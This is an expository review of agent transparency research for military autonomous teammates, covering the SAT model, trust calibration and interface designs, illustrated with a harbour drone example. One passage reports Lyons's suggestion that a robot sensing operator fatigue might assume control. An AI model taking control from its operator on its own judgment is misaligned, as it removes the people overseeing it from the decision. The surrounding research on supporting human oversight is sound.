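# Agent Transparency for Military Autonomous Teammates: Models, Displays and Experimental Evidence

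## Why operators need to see into an autonomous agent

Agent transparency is the practice of showing a human operator what an autonomous agent is doing and why, what outcomes it predicts, and its level of confidence. In this field, an agent is software or a robot that senses, plans, and recommends or acts with some independence. The operator supervises the agent and can accept, change or reject its proposals. Much of the research comes from US military laboratories and concerns simulated teammates, such as planning software that assigns aircraft, ground robots and boats to guard a base, or a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad.

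Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) write in *Humans and Autonomy*, an Army Research Laboratory report, that the word "autonomous" may be misleading in a military setting because every combat system remains under ultimate human control. They compare the agent to a soldier under a commander. The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, defines a machine as automated if it follows fixed rules without deviation and as autonomous if it composes different courses of action and selects among them. An autonomous agent therefore makes choices that ordinary automation doesn't, and an outside observer can see what it chose but not why.

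### Driving a vehicle and supervising one

A driver steers, sees the vehicle respond and corrects, whether from a cab or by remote control. Someone steering a bomb-disposal robot remotely may see poorly, but knows why it turned left. Under supervisory control, the operator sets a goal and the agent works out the steps, so the operator doesn't automatically know why the agent acts as it does, but still has to intervene when something looks wrong.

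Barnes and colleagues describe IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), a base-defence project in which a mission starts from an objective, called a "play". A software planner picks the vehicles and sensors and computes the routes, and other software monitors progress. The operator can adjust the plan or choose an option the planner ranked lower. If a boat then changes course, the cause may be an obstacle, a fuel shortage, a new priority or a fault, and all four look the same on a map.

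The supervisor also looks away from each vehicle, as the arrangement intends. Researchers estimate how many vehicles one person can handle from neglect time (how long a vehicle can run unattended) and interaction time (how long the operator spends on it at each visit). In theory, a vehicle that runs alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention leaves time for four more like it. Barnes and colleagues object that this calculation holds only if the demands come on a predictable schedule, which they do not in combat. Three vehicles may need help in the same minute, and the operator turns to each without knowing what it has been doing.

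Operators also do not always have time to catch up. A system that must avoid a collision cannot wait for permission. Against an incoming missile, an operator may hold a veto until a critical moment, after which the defences act automatically. That veto may last only seconds, and an operator who does not already understand what the system is about to do can hardly use it.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) lists the common problems of supervisory control as operator error, difficulty in keeping track of the situation, and misplaced trust. It also describes Army simulations in which RoboLeader, an agent that acts as an intermediary between one operator and a team of robots, lowered the workload operators reported and improved their performance. When the researchers gave RoboLeader a high degree of autonomy, though, operators began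 to go along with it uncritically. Because the agent was handling more of the work, they were "out of the loop" and no longer followed the work closely enough to notice a mistake.

### Relying too much and too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced the field's standard terms for these failures. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads operators to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate whatever they can without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

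In *Trust in Automation*, the review that most later work on transparency draws on, Lee and See (2004) describe a case of over-reliance and a case of under-use. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. In an earlier Army report, *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) observed that operators often under-use automated aids and often over-rely on them.

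Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which make up a larger share of alarms when the thing to be detected is rare. Suppose a sensor detects 99 of every 100 roadside bombs and raises a false alarm on 1 of every 100 clear stretches of road, and suppose 1 stretch in 1,000 holds a bomb. Over 1,000 stretches, the operator gets about eleven alarms, ten of them false. An operator who starts ignoring the alarms has good reason to, but will miss the bomb.

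Complacency and automation bias are closely related to misuse. Complacency is accepting an agent's output, or failing to check it, when the situation calls for a check. Automation bias is the tendency to use the machine's output in place of other evidence. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, separate the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the automation raised no alert. In an error of commission, the operator follows the automation despite signs that it is wrong, as when a convoy takes the road the planner recommends despite an intelligence report of an ambush there. High workload, inexperience and high reliability all encourage automation bias, so a reliable agent's rare mistakes are harder to catch.

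The evidence that Lee and See review does not support the idea that some people are simply the complacent type, whom an army could screen out. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, with automation of constant reliability, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. One experiment does not settle the matter, but it is a reason to be cautious about predicting people's behaviour from their attitudes.

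Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as an attitude, the operator's expectation that the agent will help achieve the operator's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the operator has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, what the operator does with the agent's advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because an operator may trust an agent and still lack the time to engage it.

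Calibrated trust matches what the agent can do. Overtrust exceeds the agent's capability and tends to lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and tends to lead to disuse. Lee and See also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If an agent is right 95 per cent of the time on open roads and 60 per cent of the time in towns, an operator whose trust barely drops when the agent enters a town has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust applies to the right part of the system at the right time. An operator whose trust is specific can trust the route planner while doubting the threat detector, or doubt the detector only in fog.

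An overall reliability figure cannot support trust of this kind. An operator who knows that the agent is right four times in five still does not know which recommendations are wrong. The basic argument for transparency is that the operator also needs information about the current recommendation. A good display therefore should not raise trust in every case. Chen and colleagues state explicitly that showing more about an unreliable agent ought to make people trust it less.

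### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information that can support an operator's trust into three bases: performance, process and purpose. Chen and colleagues illustrate each with an unmanned vehicle.

- Performance is what the automation does and how well it has done it, including its reliability and predictability. The operator should know that the vehicle tends to be unreliable in certain terrain but can mark threats accurately with a laser pointer.
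- Process is how the automation works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. The operator should know whether the vehicle only monitors an area or actually identifies threats, and within what distance.
- Purpose is why the automation exists, and whether the present job falls within what its designers intended. The operator should know that the vehicle is there to detect threats along a route.

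People use one basis for trust to infer another. A long record of success suggests that the vehicle's method is sound, and knowing the method lets an operator guess how the vehicle will do somewhere new. Trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile. An operator who knows only the success rate has no other reason to trust the vehicle after the first bad failure, whereas one who understands the method can tell whether the failure was a one-off or is likely to happen again.

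Much of the support for this scheme comes from research on trust between people, such as partners, managers and employees. Lee and See extend this research to machines but acknowledge that doing so has its difficulties. They also warn that making information available does not guarantee appropriate trust, since people must be able to absorb it. Lee later proposed that displays show all three bases and their history in simplified graphics to avoid overwhelming the operator.

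### Situation awareness

The other half of the theory concerns knowledge of the situation, or situation awareness, and comes from aviation. Early definitions were narrow. *A Theory of Situation Assessment* reproduces one from 1982 that refers to envisioning the current and future positions of "Red and Blue aircraft" and surface threats. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, generalised the idea in 1988. She divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future.

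When a fighter pilot's radar shows two enemy aircraft turning north, perception is seeing the contacts and their heading. Comprehension is realising that the turn will put them between the pilot and home base, and projection is working out that they will be within missile range in two minutes. The levels build on one another, so a pilot who misses the contacts on the screen has nothing to comprehend or project.

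In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley cites a 1991 review of 175 military aviation mishaps that found problems with situation awareness were the leading causal factor. Investigators assign such causes in hindsight, when it is easy to see what a crew should have noticed, so the finding is better evidence that the problem is common than of its exact size. The review also concerns crews flying their own aircraft, whereas the supervisor of an autonomous agent has to keep track of both the battlefield and the agent, including what the agent has detected and what it will do next. The situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, published by Chen and colleagues in 2014, adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to organize what an agent should show.

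### Who began the research

Chen and colleagues wrote their report for the Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative, a Defense Department programme then less than a year old. Cronk (2013), in *Cost-saving Pilot Programs to Support Warfighter Autonomy*, an American Forces Press Service article, reports that seven projects were chosen from more than 50 submissions, at an estimated cost of about $45 million over three years. The ideas came from the Department's own laboratories. McNally (2016), in *Autonomy researchers discuss future recommendations*, says the programme aimed to attract proposals from "bench-level scientists and engineers" and to get the services to work together.

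Pentagon officials said the seven projects were meant to produce more capable systems, reduce the mental load on operators and supervisors, and lower costs. They did not list transparency as an aim, and they said that none of the projects concerned autonomous weapons. But two of the projects had to address the supervisor's problem. One was the Autonomous Squad Member, a ground robot meant to move with infantry. The other was an interface through which an operator could "call a play" for unmanned aircraft or take manual control. IMPACT uses the same idea of plays, although the 2013 list does not include that name. The Army researchers turned to transparency because operators in earlier studies had doubted agents' actions, being unable to tell what state the agent was in or why it behaved as it did.

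The Defense Science Board's study came in 2016, too late to have started any of this, but it gave the work a wider justification. The Board named trust as central to the military's adoption of autonomy and listed six barriers to it:

- The machine senses and reasons unlike a human, and so may work from different assumptions about the same scene.
- It lacks awareness of itself or its environment, and may not register that it has left the conditions its designers planned for.
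- Teammates cannot easily observe it, predict it, redirect it or audit its decisions afterwards.
- Human and machine do not share an understanding of their goals. In several airliner accidents of the 1990s the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was executing a go-around.
- The interface is too slow or clumsy for urgent work.
- The machine learns, and outgrows the tests it once passed.

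A better display can directly help with the third, fourth and fifth of these barriers. It can do little about the second, because an agent that has not detected that it is operating beyond its abilities has no warning to display. Transparency is limited to what the agent's software registers, and the software may not register the worst failures.

### What the evidence must answer

A transparency display is useful only if it helps operators accept an agent's good advice and reject its bad advice. Operators who see an agent's reasons may well agree with it more often, but that would not improve their reliance on it if they also agreed more often when it was wrong.

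Chen and colleagues expected more information to increase the operator's workload because there is more to read. They thought the agent could offset part of this increase by doing some of the operator's calculations, such as estimating the chance of success. In the missile case above, even a few extra seconds of reading could use up the time the operator has to veto.

Laboratory results may not hold in the field. Lee and See cite a 1996 study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did, so results from one group may not apply to the other. Laboratory scenarios also rarely include an adversary who is trying to deceive the machine, which the Defense Science Board considered a defining feature of military use. The Board reported that in 2016 people still operated the vast majority of the Pentagon's unmanned vehicles by remote control, so the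 experimenters were mostly designing displays for a job that few soldiers yet had.

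## The situation awareness-based agent transparency model

Chen and colleagues define agent transparency as how well an interface lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning process. On this definition, displaying more of what the agent computes makes an interface more transparent only if it helps the operator understand the agent. Publishing the agent's source code, for example, would not make it transparent to a sergeant who has thirty seconds to approve its plan. The SAT model sorts the information that could help an operator into three levels.

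### What belongs to each level

At Level 1, the interface shows the agent's current state, its goals and intentions, and the action it proposes. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind that action, including the constraints (limits on the plan, such as a no-fly zone) and affordances (conditions that help it, such as a clear line of sight) the agent considered. Level 3 covers the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions. In the briefing slides *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Chen (2021) phrases the levels as questions about what the agent is trying to achieve, why it is acting that way, and what the operator should expect.

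Level 2 can also include what information the agent lacks. For the squad robot, Chen and colleagues describe a cell tower icon that means the robot needs information about signal strength along a route. A soldier who knows the area can then confirm that the robot will keep its connection.

The three SAT levels follow Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, but they describe the information that an interface supplies about the agent rather than a person's knowledge of the whole situation.

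A second source is the beliefs-desires-intentions framework, which Rao and Georgeff published in 1995 as a way of describing rational agents. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, Bhaskara (2017) explains beliefs as the information the agent has about the world, desires as the goals it has reason to pursue, and intentions as the desires it has committed to achieving. The agent updates its beliefs from its sensors and from messages, selects a goal, and carries out a plan. For example, a drone might believe that a boat is approaching and have two desires, to identify the boat and to finish its patrol. If it commits only to identifying the boat, only that desire becomes an intention. If the drone then flies the wrong way, the cause could be a false belief or a badly chosen goal. The operator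 needs to know which, because correcting a belief won't help if the goal is wrong.

The third source is Lee's scheme of purpose, process and performance. Chen and colleagues place all three at Level 1, where purpose is the agent's current goal, process is its intent, planning and progress, and performance is how it is doing now. Lee and See define process and performance more broadly. Their process also includes the automation's method, much of which belongs with the reasoning at Level 2. Their performance also includes the automation's past record, which Chen and colleagues list under both Level 2 and Level 3. Two designers who followed the model faithfully could therefore put the same item at different levels.

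### One decision at every level

Chen and colleagues mention a case in which an agent does not choose the vehicle closest to the target because that vehicle lacks a capability the task requires. Suppose an unknown boat is twelve minutes from a harbour, and the operator wants to identify it. Drone A is three minutes from the boat and carries a daylight camera. Drone B is seven minutes away and carries a radar that works through fog. The agent recommends Drone B. The display might read as follows, with invented figures.

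| Level | Text on the display |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | Task: identify the boat. Proposed action: send Drone B by the coastal route. Drone A stays on patrol. |
| Level 2 | Drone A is nearer but has only a daylight camera. There is fog off the north pier. Drone B's radar works in fog. |
| Level 3 | Drone B will arrive in 7 minutes, 5 minutes before the boat reaches the harbour. Chance of identifying the boat: 85 per cent. Fuel on return: 30 per cent. |
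| +U | The fog report is 50 minutes old. The agent assumes that the fog has not lifted. |

With Level 1 alone, the operator sees the agent pass over the nearer drone and may overrule a correct recommendation because it looks like a mistake. Level 2 explains the choice, which lets the operator check the reason for it. If a sentry on the pier has just reported clear skies, for example, Drone A could do the job four minutes sooner. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* points out that people often have information the agent lacks and can tell it to drop a constraint that no longer matters. To do that, they have to know that the agent is applying the constraint.

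The Level 3 line shows whether seven minutes is soon enough and how much fuel the flight will use. The +U line shows which of the agent's assumptions is most worth checking.

### Why an operator can skip a level

Chen and colleagues say that the levels of transparency, unlike Endsley's levels, need not build on one another, because they are different aspects of transparency. They give the example of an operator short of time, who may need only the proposed action (Level 1) and the projected outcome (Level 3). In the harbour, "send Drone B" and "arrives in 7 minutes, 85 per cent" might be enough for a quick approval.

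The operator can skip the reasoning because the agent's projection is already on the screen, whereas a fighter pilot has to work out what will happen from an understanding of the present. But an operator who skips the reasoning has no way to check the projection. If the fog has lifted, a hurried operator will approve the slower drone without learning that fog influenced the choice.

In 2017, Bhaskara noted that nobody had tested the claim about Levels 1 and 3. Chen has since warned that projections may lead operators to over-trust an unreliable agent. The shortcut therefore seems safest when the agent is known to be reliable, but an operator with only a few seconds may be unable to tell whether it is.

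### Showing it without more text

The table above holds about ninety words, which is a lot for an operator to read while a boat is approaching. Chen and colleagues collect several ways to show the same kinds of information graphically. In FLEX-IT, a prototype control interface for unmanned vehicles, a dashed line on the map marks a route the agent is considering. The line becomes solid when the operator confirms the plan, so the operator can quickly tell a proposed route from a confirmed one.

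Many of the ideas for Level 2 come from Kilgore and Voshell, who apply ecological interface design, a method that represents abstract quantities by visible features, such as the thickness of a line, that people can take in quickly. They suggest that the size of a vehicle's icon show its time to target, with the largest icon for the vehicle that will arrive first, and that the icon's opacity show how well the vehicle suits the mission. Drone A would appear as a large, faint icon and Drone B as a smaller, solid one. The operator could see why the agent passed over the nearer drone and would not have to open a menu and remember its contents.

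They also propose showing fuel as a grid of blocks that together represent a full tank. Different colours mark the fuel that each successive plan will use, and grey blocks mark the reserve. A bright red line marks the level at which the vehicle's orders require it to refuel. When the agent suggests a new plan, the fuel it needs appears as highlighted blocks. Any that fall below the line turn red, so the operator can see without doing the subtraction that the plan uses too much fuel.

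Another design is for a vehicle that has lost contact. A red X marks where communication failed, and a dashed line leads to a second X at the vehicle's original destination. Another dashed line shows where the vehicle is programmed to go when it loses contact. The operator can still see what the vehicle should be doing, but cannot confirm that it is doing so.

These ideas conflict if a designer uses them all. In one part of the 2014 report, a larger icon means an earlier arrival, while in another it means a better fit with the plan. Among the principles for the squad robot, a smaller icon means more uncertainty. On a screen that combined all three, a small icon could mean that a vehicle was far away, unsuitable or uncertain. Chen and colleagues were collecting proposals and asked other researchers to compare such designs experimentally.

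### Two predictions about trust and workload

Chen and colleagues predicted that, with a transparent display, operators' trust would match the agent's reliability, so that it would be low for an unreliable agent, moderate for a somewhat reliable one and high for a perfectly reliable one. They expected operators to make better decisions about when to use the agent as a result, and so to perform better.

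Later findings are harder to interpret. In Chen's summary of the research up to 2021, operators' trust tended to rise with transparency, although the agent's reliability may have affected trust more than transparency did. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports that trust rose only up to a point, and that adding information about uncertainty to the interface did not raise it further. Neither result contradicts the prediction, because better calibration means more trust if an agent is usually right and people start out sceptical. A proper test would show people the same display with a reliable agent and with an unreliable one, and see whether trust rose for the first and fell for the second.

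*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests that an agent that reveals when it is uncertain may gain trust even if it is less reliable, because operators come to trust it to indicate when it may be wrong. An operator could then trust the agent more in general while trusting a particular recommendation less. A single questionnaire score for trust would combine the two.

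Even well-calibrated trust does not guarantee a good decision. Chen and colleagues include in their table of possible outcomes an operator who correctly overrides a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. An operator in the harbour might rightly reject Drone B and then send a third drone that lacks the fuel to get there. Showing the agent's reasoning helps the operator find the fault, but choosing a better plan also requires enough information about the alternatives.

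The other prediction was that workload would rise with the amount of information. Chen and colleagues thought designers could limit the increase with integrated displays, as Lee had proposed. If the fog report, sensor list and map are on three separate screens, the operator has to put the explanation together, whereas a single faint icon conveys most of it at once.

By 2021, Chen had reported no significant increases in workload as transparency increased. This does not rule out the original worry that transparency adds to workload, because the displays may have been integrated well enough to prevent an increase, or the experiments may have been too small to detect one. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes effects in both directions. Keeping track of the agent can compete with the operator's other tasks for the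 same mental resources, but a display that makes the relevant information easy to find also makes it easier to work out what the agent is doing.

### The 2018 revision

In the 2014 model, information flows from the agent to the operator. Chen and five co-authors revised it in 2018 for agents that can learn from people or at least understand their input. The revised model keeps the three levels but makes transparency two-way. The agent shows its goals, reasoning and projections, and the operator can tell the agent theirs.

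The revision also adds information about teamwork. Human and agent each need to know which tasks belong to whom, which they share, and what the other can do. The squad robot's display begins to provide this information by showing what the robot perceives its human teammates to be doing. If the display shows the soldiers advancing when they have taken cover, they can see that the robot is about to act on a mistake.

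The result is called the Dynamic SAT model because a change in one part of the agent's decision leads to changes in the others. In the paper's example, an imaginary vehicle has to visit a tree and a sign. When it chooses the tree as its goal, it starts to consider the constraints on the way there, and its projections include reaching the tree but not the sign. If it meets an obstruction, its projections change again. These effects, from goals to reasoning and from both to projections, are called feed-forward loops.

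Feedback runs in the other direction. The vehicle uses what it has learned about the obstruction's location to reason about how to reach the sign, and picks a route that avoids the obstruction. It projects that it will arrive, but it gets stuck in a mud puddle. Because its state no longer matches its projection, it adopts a new goal, getting out of the mud, and the feed-forward process begins again.

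The operator has a "privileged loop" into this process and can step in at any point to change the plan, question the reasoning or correct the expected outcome. In the harbour example, the operator could tell the agent that the fog has lifted. The agent would then drop the requirement for radar, recommend Drone A instead and shorten the expected arrival time to three minutes. All three levels of the display would have to change together, because leaving the old arrival time on the screen would be worse than never having shown a projection.

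The 2018 paper describes the levels as independent and later as interrelated. These descriptions are compatible if the levels can be displayed separately but are related inside the agent. For example, an operator can understand a projected outcome without seeing the reasoning behind it, even though the outcome depends on that reasoning.

Two-way transparency was largely a proposal when the paper appeared. The researchers planned to add controls to the squad robot's display so that a soldier could change the priority of its constraints. For the planning agent, they suggested a chat box, which would require either extensive operator training or an agent that could reliably understand ordinary language. They also hoped that two-way communication would prevent information overload by letting operators specify what they needed. That is plausible when there is time for an exchange, but asking would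 take up more of an already overloaded operator's time.

### Do the levels measure kind or amount?

Most experiments built on the model compare displays that add one level at a time: Level 1, then Levels 1 and 2, then all three. As Bhaskara observes, the amount of information rises with the level. If operators perform better with all three levels, the cause may be the projections or the additional information, and if they perform worse, it may be misleading projections or a crowded screen. Separating these explanations would require displays that omit lower levels, such as the combination of Levels 1 and 3 that Chen and colleagues recommend for hurried operators.

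Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022), in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, came closer to doing this. They recruited 180 people online to play a game about defending cities against missiles, 30 per cent of which were not heading for a city. Each participant saw one of six visual aids, two for each level, so higher levels did not include the lower ones. Participants played with and without an agent that helped them aim.

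When participants aimed for themselves, numbers showing which missiles to shoot first (Level 1) and lines showing the missiles' paths (Level 2) each raised precision (the share of their hits that were real threats) by 5 percentage points compared with playing unaided. An aid that showed the agent's planned sequence of targets, which the researchers assigned to Level 3, reduced the share of threats that participants hit by 9 points.

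The experiment suggests that the particular picture on the screen can matter more than its level, but it does not support a general rule that lower levels are more useful. The other Level 1 aid, which marked threats and non-threats with coloured shapes, left precision a point below unaided play and did significantly worse than the numbers. Two aids at the same level therefore differed as much as aids at different levels. The planned sequence of targets is also a proposed action rather than an expected result, so Chen and colleagues would place it at Level 1. Rounds of the game lasted only two minutes, so the results may not apply to operators who have time to compare two plans.

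Chen and colleagues could best reply that they never presented the levels as increasing amounts of transparency. They wrote in 2014 that an operator may not need all three, and a designer can use the model as a checklist of what an operator might want to know without assuming that more is better. On this reading, treating kinds of information as amounts is a fault in the experiments, not the model. The reply is fair, but it limits how far the experiments can support the model. A result that favours the fullest display doesn't show which level produced the benefit, so a designer with room for only one more line of text still doesn't know what to add.

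### Does uncertainty belong only to Level 3?

Chen and colleagues place uncertainty at Level 3 because, according to the 2018 paper, a projection depends on many factors whose outcomes may not be precisely known. But an agent can also be uncertain about the present. It may not know exactly where the boat is, which is Level 1 information, or whether there is still fog, which is part of its reasoning at Level 2.

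In the +U version of the squad robot's display, a shaded area around an icon marks uncertainty about where a hazard or event is, yet the 2018 paper lists the same icons as Level 1 information. Experiments have also been inconsistent about separating uncertainty from projections. One study of a planning agent introduced the two together, while its successor added uncertainty as a separate step. A benefit from "Level 3" in the first study could therefore come from either projections or uncertainty.

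The original arrangement can be defended on the grounds that uncertainty about the present matters to the operator mainly because it affects the outcome. If Drone B will identify the boat whether or not there is fog, the operator has little reason to care how old the weather report is. The agent could combine all its uncertainties into one probability of success, which would give the operator less to read.

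That works if the operator can only accept or refuse. An operator who can also check the facts or correct the agent, as the 2018 revision intends, needs to know which item is in doubt. The operator can't tell what to check from a fall from 85 to 60 per cent, but would know to call the pier after seeing a note that the fog report is old. For this operator, it makes more sense to mark uncertainty on whichever item is in doubt, at any level, as the squad robot's designers did.

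## Other accounts of what transparency is

The SAT model is one of several accounts of what an operator needs to know about an agent. In the harbour example, the agent recommends Drone B, whose radar works in fog, over the nearer Drone A. Other researchers would display different information for this decision, and some would move most of the explanation into training.

### Lyons's six models

In *Being Transparent about Transparency*, Lyons (2013), then at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, objected that researchers had confined transparency to a few things, such as explanations of unexpected behaviour and reliability figures. He proposed six kinds of information for a robot to convey, which he called models. The first four cover the robot and its surroundings, and the last two cover the human and the team. The harbour entries below are invented.

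| Model | What the operator should understand | In the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Why the system exists, and how it will treat people, including whether it can override an order | The agent assigns drones to identify boats. It never launches one without approval. |
| Task | The goal, the current step, progress, and the robot's ability to do this job | Choosing a drone for the boat. Drone A's camera is unreliable in fog. |
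| Analytical | The principles by which the robot decides | The agent weighs distance, sensor type and the weather report from the pier. |
| Environment | Terrain, weather, hostility and time limits | Fog off the north pier. The boat arrives in 12 minutes. |
| Teamwork | Who does what, and how much autonomy the robot has at present | The agent plans. The operator approves the launch and classifies the boat. |
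| Human state | What the robot has detected about the person's workload, emotions or fatigue | Four alerts are waiting for the operator. The agent offers to handle two. |

The task and analytical models overlap with SAT Levels 1 and 2. Lyons has no separate category for predicted results, such as Drone B's arrival time, but he covers the division of work, which the SAT model did not add until its 2018 revision.

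The argument for such a broad list is that an operator can misunderstand an agent in many ways. Lyons describes a search robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, while one who believes it is flying back to base will suspect a fault. In the harbour example, an operator could understand why the agent chose Drone B and still lose four minutes because the operator and the agent were each waiting for the other to launch it.

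But the list gives designers no guidance on what to leave out, and Lyons warns that too much information may confuse and frustrate users. He answers this partly through training, where operators can learn the intentional and analytical models, so a display need not carry all six. He therefore advises caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because a deep understanding of the robot could change how much people rely on it.

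Acting on the human-state model could change the division of work just when the operator is least able to keep track of it. Lyons suggests that a robot that senses an operator is overloaded might recommend taking on more of the work, and might even assume control if the operator's fatigue becomes a safety concern.

### Seeing into the machine and seeing through it

Researchers distinguish two senses of transparency. "Seeing into" means being able to see how something works, as with a clock in a glass case, while "seeing through" means looking past something without noticing it, as with a clean window. Most work on autonomous agents uses the first sense. For example, *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020) starts from the difficulty people have working with automation that conceals its inner workings.

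On the seeing-through view, the operator should be able to focus on the task as if the machine were not there. A good remote arm, for example, lets a bomb-disposal operator concentrate on the wire rather than the motors. In the harbour example, the screen would show the fog bank, how far each drone can see inside it, and how far each can fly in the next twelve minutes, but little about the agent. The operator could tell at a glance that Drone A would arrive first but see almost nothing in the fog.

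Ecological interface design is the best-developed method for building such screens. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set it out around 1990 for industrial plants. Before considering the automation, the designer analyses the work and describes it at several levels, from its purposes, through the physical laws and limits that govern it, down to the equipment. One can move up a level to see why something is there, or down a level to see how it is achieved. The designer then draws the limits so the operator can see directly whether an action stays within them. For the harbour, the purpose is to identify boats before they arrive, the limits are time, visibility and fuel, and the equipment is two drones with different sensors.

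This approach lets the operator check a recommendation without relying on the agent's reasoning, whereas an explanation from the agent would repeat any mistake in that reasoning. If a sentry reports clear skies and someone updates the map, the area Drone A can see expands on the screen. The operator then notices that Drone A, which is nearer, is adequate for the task, even if the agent still recommends the other drone.

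*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) offers some support. Participants in two experiments supervised a convoy with help from an agent that suggested new routes. In the first, they had information only about their current route, and access to the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. In the second, they also had information about the suggested route, and access to the reasoning had little effect. People who can compare the routes themselves may need the agent's reasoning less, but this comparison is between separate experiments, and individuals differed notably in the second.

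The view has weaknesses as a complete account. A map drawn from a 50-minute-old fog report is as wrong as the agent, and the operator can't tell from the fog what the agent intends to do about it. Physical limits also cover only part of a military task. Fuel limits how far a drone can fly, but physics doesn't determine what the boat's captain will do.

In practice, designs mix the two senses. Kilgore and Voshell's faint icon for an unsuitable drone shows the agent's assessment but looks like a fact about the task. An operator who takes it for a fact may not think to question it.

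### Coactive design and the ability to intervene

According to the short review *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, one of the most common ways to understand transparency in human-robot interaction is as the observability and predictability of the system's behaviour. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) adds a third requirement, directability. It defines observability as making relevant parts of one's status and knowledge visible to others, predictability as acting in ways others can rely on when planning their own actions, and directability as being able to direct others and take direction from them. All three apply to the human as well as the robot.

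The requirements come from interdependence, the relationships through which two parties manage what each needs from the other. Some of these relationships are "hard", as when a robot cannot lift a load alone. Others are "soft" and merely help, as when one teammate mentions that it has started to rain. The designer lists each step of the task, rates how well each party can do it, and looks for places where the other could help. In the harbour, the agent cannot judge visibility reliably, but the operator can phone the pier. The screen should therefore show the age of the fog report (observability), the agent should always ask before it acts on an old one (predictability), and the operator should be able to enter "fog lifted" and get a new plan (directability). If the operator has nothing to contribute to a step, the screen may not need to show it, since Johnson and colleagues aim for sufficient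 rather than maximum information.

Their best evidence that operators need to control a robot's actions as well as see them comes from a simulated disaster-response competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. To make a humanoid robot pick up a hose, the team recorded a successful attempt as a script and replayed it. Neither the robot nor the operator could check the grip, and the script often failed. The team then played the script one step at a time and displayed each action in advance. The operator could now see a bad grip coming, but could only abort and write a new script. The design worked once the operator could change, repeat or skip a step. In the competition's five hose runs, operators made an average of seven corrections per run. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time.

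The team finished first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This result can't show that the design method made the difference, because the teams also differed in their walking software and much else. The operator also supervised only one robot, and someone supervising a dozen vehicles could not make seven corrections to each.

*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which 24 students delivered coloured blocks with a software agent that never made a mistake. The student and the agent could not see each other, and the agent reported only when it had finished a task. Each student played at four levels of agent autonomy. At the highest level, the students found the agent least demanding to work with but hardest to follow. The agent also got in their way at doorways far more often,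 and five of the ten blocks lost in the experiment were lost at this level.

The experiment shows that an agent that makes no errors can still be a poor teammate, but not that a better display would have helped, because no condition combined high autonomy with more information. The agent could choose which colour to fetch only at the highest level of autonomy, so that freedom may have caused some of the clashes. Completion times did not differ significantly. The researchers point out that 83 per cent of students were not fastest at the highest level, but with four levels, chance alone would give 75 per cent.

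### Miller's proposal to explain before the mission

Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher, doubts that operators in combat will have attention for any of these displays. He expects people in demanding, time-limited military settings to be too overloaded to review and evaluate an agent's performance, according to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of US experts. The agent's behaviour would have to be explained beforehand, in training, planning and briefings, or afterwards, in a debriefing.

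In the harbour, the operator and the agent's designers might agree before the shift that the agent sends radar drones into fog and asks the pier about any weather report more than half an hour old. During the mission, the screen would need to show only "Fog rule: send Drone B", or an alert when the agent departs from the rules. The crew would discuss the reasons again at the debriefing and could decide whether half an hour was the right limit.

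The proposal's advantage is that it protects the time the agent is supposed to save. If an agent makes thirty decisions an hour and each explanation takes a minute to read, reading them takes half the operator's time. Training can also give operators experience of failure. Lyons cites a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in which people who worked with unreliable automation adopted good strategies for calibrating their trust more readily than people who worked with highly reliable automation.

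The main difficulty is that agents and battles both change. The National Academies committee notes that some researchers reach the opposite conclusion to Miller's. If a system keeps learning, what operators learned about it in training goes out of date, and they will need more information in real time. Even conventional software can change through a remote update with little notice to the operator. A briefing also cannot cover everything that might go wrong. The committee leaves the question open and asks researchers to determine what operators should learn before, during and after a mission for particular kinds of operation.

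Planning can cover stable rules that operators can learn before the shift, such as the one about radar and fog. The display can then show information that is available only during the shift, such as the age of today's fog report.

### Displays and explanations of learned models

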